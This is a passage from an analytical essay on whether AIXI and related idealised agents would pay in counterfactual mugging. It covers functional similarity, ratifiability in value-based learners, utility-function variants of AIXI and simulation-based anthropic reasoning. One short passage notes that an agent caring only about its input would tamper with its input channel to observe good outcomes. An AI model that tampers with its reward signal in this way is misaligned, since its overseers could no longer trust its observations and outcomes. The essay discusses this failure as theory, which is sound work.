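Meulemans and colleagues measure this kind of link by comparing a universe's weight with the weight it would have if the agent's policy and its surroundings were independent. Suppose there are two equally likely universes, one in which both twins cooperate and one in which both defect. If the twins' choices were independent, each of these universes would have a weight of ½ × ½ = ¼. Each actually has a weight of ½, which is twice as large and so counts as one bit of what they call functional similarity. An agent with no such link anywhere in its prior behaves just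 like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They prove that a universal prior always contains some link on average, since a universe with similar agents takes less code to describe than one where every agent is different.

Meulemans and colleagues' main result about behaviour applies to agents with a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent's prior gives some weight to the universe it is really in, including the agent itself. They prove that such agents come to play approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how far the others' choices correlate with its own. These equilibria can support cooperation in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where standard game theory allows only defection. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, since agents that do not believe they are similar may still defect. Joint AIXI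 lacks a grain of truth because it is not among its own hypotheses, so Meulemans and colleagues constructed a class of universes that contains the kind of agents they study.

### Where the evidence stops

Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. If the universes are deterministic, choosing an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else, so the agent picks the action that leaves the most rewarding ones. But percepts also rule out universes: once the agent sees tails, the universes in which the coin landed heads are gone, and no action can restore them. In the remaining universes, the agent loses $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses, so it refuses.

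Planning ahead would not change this. Meulemans and colleagues point out that one can always construct an ordinary agent that behaves identically by giving it ρ's percept probabilities as its only environment. In that environment, the agent's answer on tails does not affect the payout on heads.

The twin's choice can lose its influence in the same way. If a screen showed the agent that its twin had already cooperated, defecting would earn 3 and cooperating 2, so the agent would defect. The agent's action is useful evidence only about things it has not yet observed and that will still affect its reward.

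| Problem | What the action is evidence about | Can that still affect the agent's reward? | Choice | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | The twin's move | Yes | Cooperate | Meulemans and colleagues |
| Newcomb's problem | The contents of the box | Yes | One box | Everitt and colleagues, for action-evidential agents |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | Omega's prediction | Yes | Pay | Derived here |
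| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Omega's prediction | No | Refuse | Derived here |

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a variant of counterfactual mugging, people who see tails can also win the $10,000. Here the agent pays if paying raises its confidence that Omega predicted payment by more than one percentage point, assuming the money arrives after the agent answers.

Meulemans and colleagues chose action-evidential theory partly because it allows cooperation between similar agents and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities, which the theory uses. They set aside the policy-evidential version and functional decision theory, a relative of the updateless approach, as hard to formalise in their setting. Neither choice bears on whether the agent should care about a branch it has ruled out.

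Even if Omega showed heads to one real copy of such an agent and tails to another, the copy that saw tails would keep its $100 because, like AIXI, it counts only its own rewards.

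## Could any history show that the unseen branch matters?

AIXI and its self-modelling variants refuse to pay after a history that may contain little more than Omega's announcement. A longer or stranger history might lead them to pay. AIXI learns about the world only by observing it, so if the heads branch matters to its decision, it ought to be able to learn this from some sequence of observations.

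### What observations cannot tell apart

We can derive a limit on such sequences from Hutter's formula. Let *h* be a history that ends with Omega's report of tails and its request for $100. After conditioning on *h*, AIXI gives an action *a* the value

$$Q(h, a) = \sum_{q} w_q(h)\, F_q(h, a)$$

where *w<sub>q</sub>*(*h*) is the weight of program *q*, and *F<sub>q</sub>*(*h*, *a*) is the future reward that *q* outputs if AIXI takes action *a* and then carries on with its plan.

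Suppose two programs both fit *h* and would give the same outputs from then on, whatever AIXI did, but Omega would have paid $10,000 on heads in the first and nothing in the second. Both programs remain after conditioning, and the ratio of their weights stays the same however many more cycles pass. They also have the same *F* for every action and plan, so moving weight from one to the other leaves *Q* unchanged.

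AIXI therefore cannot find out which program is true, and would make the same choice if it could. The argument also covers hypotheses that involve chance, as long as they agree on the probability of *h* and of everything that might follow it. AIXI will pay only if its history makes it expect that paying now will bring it more than $100 later.

The two programs have to agree even about actions that AIXI never takes. *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a LessWrong post about running an approximation of AIXI on a physical computer, shows why. In one model of the world, the agent's outputs control the signals on the computer's output wire. In another, the outputs do nothing, because the laws of physics already determine what the computer will send. Both models predict every observation correctly, but they disagree about what would happen if the agent did something else. By the post's estimate, the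 second model is around 10,000 bits simpler, because it does not have to specify where the outputs enter the world, so it gets almost all the weight. (A commenter objected that Hutter's definition supplies the actions for free, so the estimate does not apply to AIXI itself.)

In the mugging, a model in which AIXI's outputs do nothing adds the same amount to the value of paying and of refusing, so the choice depends on programs with less weight. If models of this kind had 98% of the weight, a program predicting that paying $100 now would bring $10,000 later would need just over 1% of the other 2%, or about 0.02% of the total, to make AIXI pay. This makes it easier for a strange hypothesis to change AIXI's choice, but the hypothesis must still be about AIXI's own future rewards.

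Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, studied a related limit. A POMDP is an environment with a hidden state that changes in response to the agent's actions. One of Armstrong's examples amounts to a machine with two buttons, where pressing either one shows a red or a green light with equal probability. In one version the two buttons' colours are independent, and in another they always match because a hidden state fixes both. An agent that can press only one button sees red half the time in both versions, so it can never tell them apart. Two agents could tell them apart if they faced the same hidden state, pressed different buttons and compared the colours they saw.

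Armstrong calls two environments *equivalent* if no single agent can distinguish them, and *counterfactually equivalent* if even several agents sharing the same environment cannot. None of Armstrong's environments responds to an agent's policy, so none contains Omega. But whether the payment on heads depends on the answer on tails is also a fact about two runs, and AIXI observes only one.

### Playing many rounds

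Suppose we drop Nesov's stipulation that you never meet Omega again, and Omega tosses a fair coin every round. On tails, it asks for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000 if the agent's latest answer on tails was "pay". AIXI's programs need no special powers to follow this rule, because the list of actions they receive includes the latest answer.

An answer of "pay" earns $10,000 on every heads until the coin next lands tails, when the agent gives a new answer. The next toss is heads with probability 1/2, the next two are both heads with probability 1/4, and so on. Let *g* be the discount per round, so that a dollar one round from now is worth *g* dollars today, and let *w* be the weight of the hypothesis that Omega follows this rule. If paying has no later effect under the other hypotheses, its expected benefit is

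$$w \times 10{,}000 \left( \frac{g}{2} + \frac{g^2}{4} + \frac{g^3}{8} + \cdots \right) = w \times 10{,}000 \times \frac{g}{2 - g}$$

Paying is better when this exceeds $100.

| Discount *g* | Value of one "pay" answer if the rule is true | Weight *w* needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $9,802 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | $8,182 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | $3,333 | 3% |
| 0.1 | $526 | 19% |
| 0.02 | $101 | 99% |

With a discount of 0.9, a weight of about 0.012 is enough for AIXI to pay. If there were one program with Omega's rule and one in which heads never pays, AIXI would pay even if the first program were six bits longer. Once it had paid, the next heads would rule out one of the two programs. The formula leaves out the value of this information, so AIXI would be willing to pay at an even lower weight.

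Here AIXI pays because of what it expects to gain from future tosses. The coin that has already landed tails plays no part in the calculation. Suppose we replace the discount with a fixed number of rounds. With one toss still to come, a "pay" answer is worth 5,000*w*, so AIXI pays if *w* is above 2%. After the last toss, which is the situation in Nesov's single offer, a "pay" answer is worth nothing, and AIXI refuses however much it trusts the rule.

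Omega could also predict what the agent would do on tails in the current round instead of remembering its last answer. None of AIXI's programs can respond to its policy, but as long as AIXI always gives the same answer, prediction and memory lead to the same payments. AIXI might therefore pay a predictor round after round because it models Omega as remembering its last answer. In the last round, a predictor foresees that AIXI would refuse on tails, so it pays nothing on heads, while a program with the memory rule still predicts $10,000.

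### What trial and error teaches

AIXI starts with a complete set of hypotheses, whereas most practical learning agents do not model the world. Bell and colleagues prove a result about *value-based* learners, which estimate the expected reward for each action in each situation. These learners adjust their estimates from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues show that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, assuming that its estimates become accurate and that it ends up almost always choosing the action with the highest estimate. If another action were better under the policy the learner had settled on, its estimates would eventually reflect this and it would switch. In Newcomb's problem, only taking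 both boxes is ratifiable, although taking one earns more.

They do not discuss counterfactual mugging, but their definitions cover it because the reward in one situation can depend on what the policy would do in another. Suppose the learner plays many rounds, and on heads Omega pays $10,000 times the probability that the learner's current policy pays on tails. After tails, paying earns −$100 and refusing earns $0. Later rounds depend on the policy, not on this one answer, so they add the same amount to both options. Refusing is therefore better by $100 under every policy, including always paying. The only ratifiable policies refuse on tails and earn nothing, whereas always paying would earn an average of $4,950 a round.

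The theorem does not guarantee that a learner will settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, where a predictor tries to be wherever the agent goes, the only ratifiable policy is to choose between the two cities at random with equal probability. A learner that always ends up favouring one action can never settle on that policy. The mugging is simpler because, if each toss is a separate episode, the rewards after tails never change, so a learner that keeps trying both answers will learn to refuse.

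A learner that stops trying both answers might settle on paying by accident. Bell and colleagues show that such a learner's final policy only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given situation meets this condition. A learner that started out falsely believing that refusing costs $200, and never tested this, could keep paying forever.

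The same kind of learner would pay the Omega who remembers, provided it counted its last answer as part of its situation and gave enough weight to later rounds. Paying would then lead to a situation in which heads is worth $10,000, and the learner would come to include that in its estimates.

Bell and colleagues also mention learners that attach values to whole policies instead of single actions. If such a learner followed each policy for many rounds, it would find that paying earns an average of $4,950 a round and refusing earns nothing, and it would learn to pay. It would pay on tails even in the last round, because it does not value that answer separately. An agent can thus learn from its history to pay without expecting anything in return for that payment, but only if it selects policies and heads has often come up and paid out. AIXI could observe the same rounds and would still value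 its last answer separately.

### Learning about Omega without playing

In one LessWrong discussion, a defender of paying argued that counterfactual mugging makes sense only if we can describe how a learning agent would become confident that it faces Omega's offer. In the defender's view, an agent that appears from nowhere with a single decision to make has learned nothing, so any behaviour would be reasonable. The agent need not have faced the offer before, because it can learn enough about the world in other ways. A critic agreed that an agent could learn that it faces the offer by watching others or by listening to someone who had proved trustworthy, but did not think the way it learned this mattered.

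AIXI can learn how Omega's payments on heads depend on answers on tails by watching others. Suppose Omega plays with pairs of identical robots, where one robot gets heads and the other gets tails. Some robots pay on tails and some refuse, in no simple pattern. AIXI sees that the robot with heads receives $10,000 exactly when its twin pays. A program without this link has to store each payment separately, so after 100 pairs, programs with the link have an advantage of about 100 bits. This evidence resembles what two agents would have if they compared their observations in Armstrong's example.

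AIXI could then meet Omega, see tails, and be almost certain that an agent like itself would have received nothing on heads because it refuses on tails. Its best programs would describe the heads branch correctly, but they would also predict that paying costs AIXI $100 and brings nothing back, so it would refuse. AIXI can therefore learn from the robots that its answer matters to the heads branch, and the derivation shows only that this knowledge can't change what AIXI does.

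More trust in Omega can even make AIXI less willing to pay. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* suggested imagining a world in which Omega is familiar and has long kept promises of this kind. A person in that world would have no reason to suspect a swindle. But an AIXI that doubted Omega might give 2% weight to programs in which the request is a test and anyone who pays gets $10,000 afterwards, which would be enough to make it pay. Omega has said that paying will have no other consequences, so a long record of true statements would reduce the weight of these programs. Once their weight fell below 1%, AIXI would refuse.

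The defender of paying also claimed that an agent handles a new problem by generalising from similar ones, so it acts rather as if it had played before. AIXI does generalise, because it gives more weight to short programs that cover many cases. If it had given money to strangers fifty times and each had repaid it a hundredfold, a simple rule that giving money away brings back more might have enough weight to make it pay Omega too. But the rule's prediction would be false in this case, and AIXI would lose its $100. The defender meant a different kind of generalisation, in which the agent learns from other cases which way of reasoning does better overall. AIXI cannot learn this, because experience changes its hypotheses but not the formula it uses to choose actions.

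### Caring about the world instead of the reward

These attempts all keep AIXI's goal, but other proposals replace it. *Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 LessWrong post by the user Anja, compares AIXI to an agent that looks at bars on a screen and tries to make them as high as possible, without connecting them to any pattern in the world. Anja replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations.

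Even with this change, an agent whose utility function counts the money in its history still refuses to pay, because a history that contains "tails" never contains the $10,000. A designer could write a utility function that gives a high score for handing money to Omega. The agent would then pay because its designer made it value paying, not because of anything it had learned about the heads branch.

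*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a reply to Anja, points out that such an agent still cares only about its input, not about parts of the world it cannot observe. If it could, it would tamper with its input channel so as to observe good things instead of making good things happen. The remedy is to let the utility function look at the program itself. The agent then maximises

$$\sum_{q} w_q(h)\, U(q, a_{1:m})$$

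where *U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1:m</sub>) is the utility of everything that happens in program *q* when it receives the actions *a*<sub>1:m</sub>, whether or not the agent ever observes it.

This agent conditions as AIXI does, so a program that computes both branches but shows the agent only the tails branch survives. If *U* counts the $10,000 in the heads branch, that money is still at stake. Like the similar agent discussed earlier, this one pays if more than 1% of the surviving weight is on programs of this kind that correctly link the $10,000 to its answer.

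The derivation at the start of this section assumed that AIXI values only a program's outputs, so its conclusion about choice does not apply to the agent with the new utility function, though its conclusion about evidence does. A program that computes only tails and a program that computes both branches can output the same observations, so nothing the agent sees will change the ratio of their weights. AIXI has no use for this ratio, but the agent with the new utility function needs it to decide whether to pay, and has to take it from its prior. Two such agents with slightly different universal machines could observe the same world all their lives and still disagree about paying Omega.

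### Coins that could not have landed heads

Whether a program ought to compute both branches depends on the coin. If a quantum event decides the toss and the many-worlds interpretation is right, the laws of physics produce both results. A program that follows those laws then computes both branches, and needs extra code only to pick out the one the agent sees. An agent that cares about everything in the program has good reason to pay, because the money goes to a real counterpart.

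Nesov excluded this case by making the coin deterministic, so that it lands tails in the overwhelming majority of worlds. If the coin lands heads in a share ε of worlds, and the agent weighs each world by its share, paying is worth 10,000ε − 100(1 − ε), which is positive if ε is above about 1%. Nesov presumably had a much smaller share in mind, and in any case asks the reader not to care about the worlds where it lands heads.

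If the coin is deterministic, a program that starts from the world's true initial state and follows its laws reaches only tails. To include heads, a program must run the world a second time from a different initial state. That takes extra code, and the heads branch it computes does not exist. An agent that wants money in the real world has no reason to count the $10,000 in that branch, even if the program fits everything the agent has observed.

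The agent also cannot find out by experiment whether the coin is of this kind. Armstrong proves that for any environment with chance events and any fixed number of turns, there is a counterfactually equivalent one in which everything is deterministic except the initial state. Even several agents sharing the environment could not tell whether chance enters at the toss or was there from the beginning. Nesov can tell his readers that the coin is deterministic, but the agent has to take this on trust too.

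A logical coin removes even the second initial state. If the parity of a distant digit of pi decides the toss, any program that calculates the digit correctly gets the same answer, wherever it starts. A program can produce the other result only by getting the digit wrong, and it then describes a world where Omega makes an arithmetic mistake, not the branch in which Omega owes $10,000. The usual updateless reply, that an agent which does not update on Omega's report still treats both results as possible, makes sense for an agent that cannot calculate the digit. But AIXI has unlimited computing power, and the program for pi is short. A rival program that reports one false digit needs extra code for the exception. If this takes seven bits or more, and there is one program of each kind, heads has less than 1% of the weight even before Omega says anything. The "repaired" AIXI, whose programs can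 read its policy, would then refuse to pay without having updated on anything.

One forum writer reached a similar conclusion about *logical inductors*, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they get more computing time. In the writer's version, Omega pays $2 if the digit falls one way, provided that the agent would hand over $1 if it fell the other way. An inductor that can already predict the digit chooses a different policy in each case:

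- If the digit is one for which Omega pays, the inductor adopts the policy of paying when asked. It is almost sure that nobody will ask, so the policy costs it next to nothing, and it collects $2.
- If the digit is one for which Omega asks, the inductor adopts the policy of refusing and keeps its dollar.

This is the best possible result in both cases. A commenter fairly objected to the example because a mugging with a logical coin is meant to use a digit that the agent cannot work out in advance.

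The writer's second doubt is about how Omega makes its prediction. Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. But because facts about pi are connected to the rest of mathematics, an inductor may calculate the digit in many ways, some heavily disguised. If Omega changes only the obvious calculations, the disguised ones still give the true digit. Two inductors that always behave alike might then receive different payments because one calculates the digit in a form that Omega fails to alter. The writer concluded that the problem is unfair, because Omega rewards how an agent thinks instead of what it does.

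Another comment under the post answers the objection that logical coins require imagining impossible worlds where mathematics is false. In its version, no one at first has enough computing time to learn anything about the digit. Omega only has to make an ordinary forecast of the probability *x* that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, everyone can calculate the digit. If it is even, Omega pays $10 with probability *x*. If it is odd, the agent can pay $1 or refuse. Before anyone can calculate the digit, a policy of always paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. But the agent must start out not knowing the digit. Once an agent conditions on the digit being odd, it compares −$1 with $0, just as it does with an ordinary coin.

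The writer also considers how much an agent should learn before it chooses a policy. Suppose a first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. Omega pays $2 if the second bit is 1, provided that the agent would pay $1 if it were 0. An agent that always pays gains 50 cents on average. An agent that looks at the first bit, and pays only if that bit is 1, gains 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents. Looking helps because the first bit stays the same when Omega works out what the agent would have done. (With Nesov's amounts, looking would make no difference, since paying is worth $2,425 even when the chance of heads is only 25%.) The writer concludes that an agent should update on everything Omega holds fixed, and choose a policy only for what Omega varies. On this view, AIXI is right to learn about Omega's honesty and the rules of the game, and its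 only mistake is to update on the toss.

### The chance of being a simulation

So far, hearing "tails" has meant that the coin landed tails. This would not follow if Omega predicts by simulating the agent. When the coin lands heads, Omega has to find out what the agent would do on tails, and it could run a copy of the agent that hears "the coin landed tails, please pay $100". An agent that hears those words might then be the copy, in which case the coin actually landed heads.

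*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines this idea for problems like Newcomb's. A CDT agent normally takes both boxes. But suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the predictor's simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box, and if it is not, taking one box loses $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by $499,500 in expectation.

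The mugging fits their model if Omega runs one simulation on heads and none on tails. Each side of the coin then produces one listener who hears "tails", so a listener should give equal probability to being the simulation and being the real agent. The real agent gets $10,000 if the simulation pays, and loses $100 if it pays itself. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss, so the listener still has reason to pay after taking account of everything it has heard.

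This reasoning depends on how many simulations Omega runs and how it uses them. A LessWrong commenter imagined an Omega that asks for $101, pays $100, and runs two simulations on heads. Two out of three listeners are then simulations, so paying seems to be worth ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101, or about $33. But judged before the toss, a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. Another commenter replied that two simulations cannot each produce the whole prize.

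That is right if Omega picks one of the simulations at random and follows its answer. Each simulation then controls only half the prize on average, so paying is slightly worse than refusing. But suppose Omega pays only if both simulations pay. If you expect the other simulation to pay, your answer decides the whole $100, so paying looks better. If you expect it to refuse, your answer doesn't affect the prize, so refusing looks better. CDT therefore allows both policies, although refusing was the better plan.

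Cooper and colleagues' results have the same limit. They prove that under certain conditions, the policy that was best beforehand is among those that CDT can recommend, given suitable beliefs about being a simulation, but it need not be the only one. An earlier post by Jessica Taylor, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, proves a similar result for agents that keep no record of the past. It uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule that gives more probability to a possibility the more observers it contains in your situation. As *CDT EDT UDT* explains, reasoning this way about where one is allows CDT to behave like updateless decision theory (UDT), but not every CDT+SIA policy is a UDT policy.

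A predictor might also work without simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, since the prediction always matches what the agent does. They can treat many such predictors as simulators, provided that the prediction changes smoothly with the agent's policy. They also show that in some problems where the prediction changes abruptly, no reasonable beliefs of this kind lead CDT to the best policy.

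The simulation also has to care about the real agent's money. In Cooper and colleagues' model, the two share one utility function, which depends on the final outcome. A simulation that wanted only its own comfort would have no reason to give up even simulated dollars so that the real agent could collect $10,000.

AIXI is that kind of agent. It can certainly have programs in which it is a simulation, but it values them only by the rewards they would output to it afterwards:

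| What the program outputs after AIXI answers | Reward for paying | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because Omega stops the simulation | None | None |
| A continued simulation of the tails branch | −$100 | $0 |
| The real heads branch, where AIXI collects any prize | +$10,000 | $0 |

The first kind of program gives AIXI no reason to prefer either answer. The second gives it a reason to refuse, as do programs in which the tails branch is real. In the third, AIXI hears "tails", answers, and then finds that the coin actually landed heads and that Omega is handing it the money. Only this third kind gives AIXI a reason to pay, and for AIXI to pay, it would have to make up about 1% of the weight in programs where the answer affects AIXI's reward.

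AIXI's experience could support a program like this. Suppose that, several times before, it had made a choice, learned that the choice had taken place in a simulation, and then received a real reward that depended on it. It might then pay Omega in a one-time deal that was new to it, even after hearing "tails", because it expected to collect the $10,000 itself. If the coin really had landed tails, AIXI would receive no prize and would have lost $100 because it wrongly predicted its own future.
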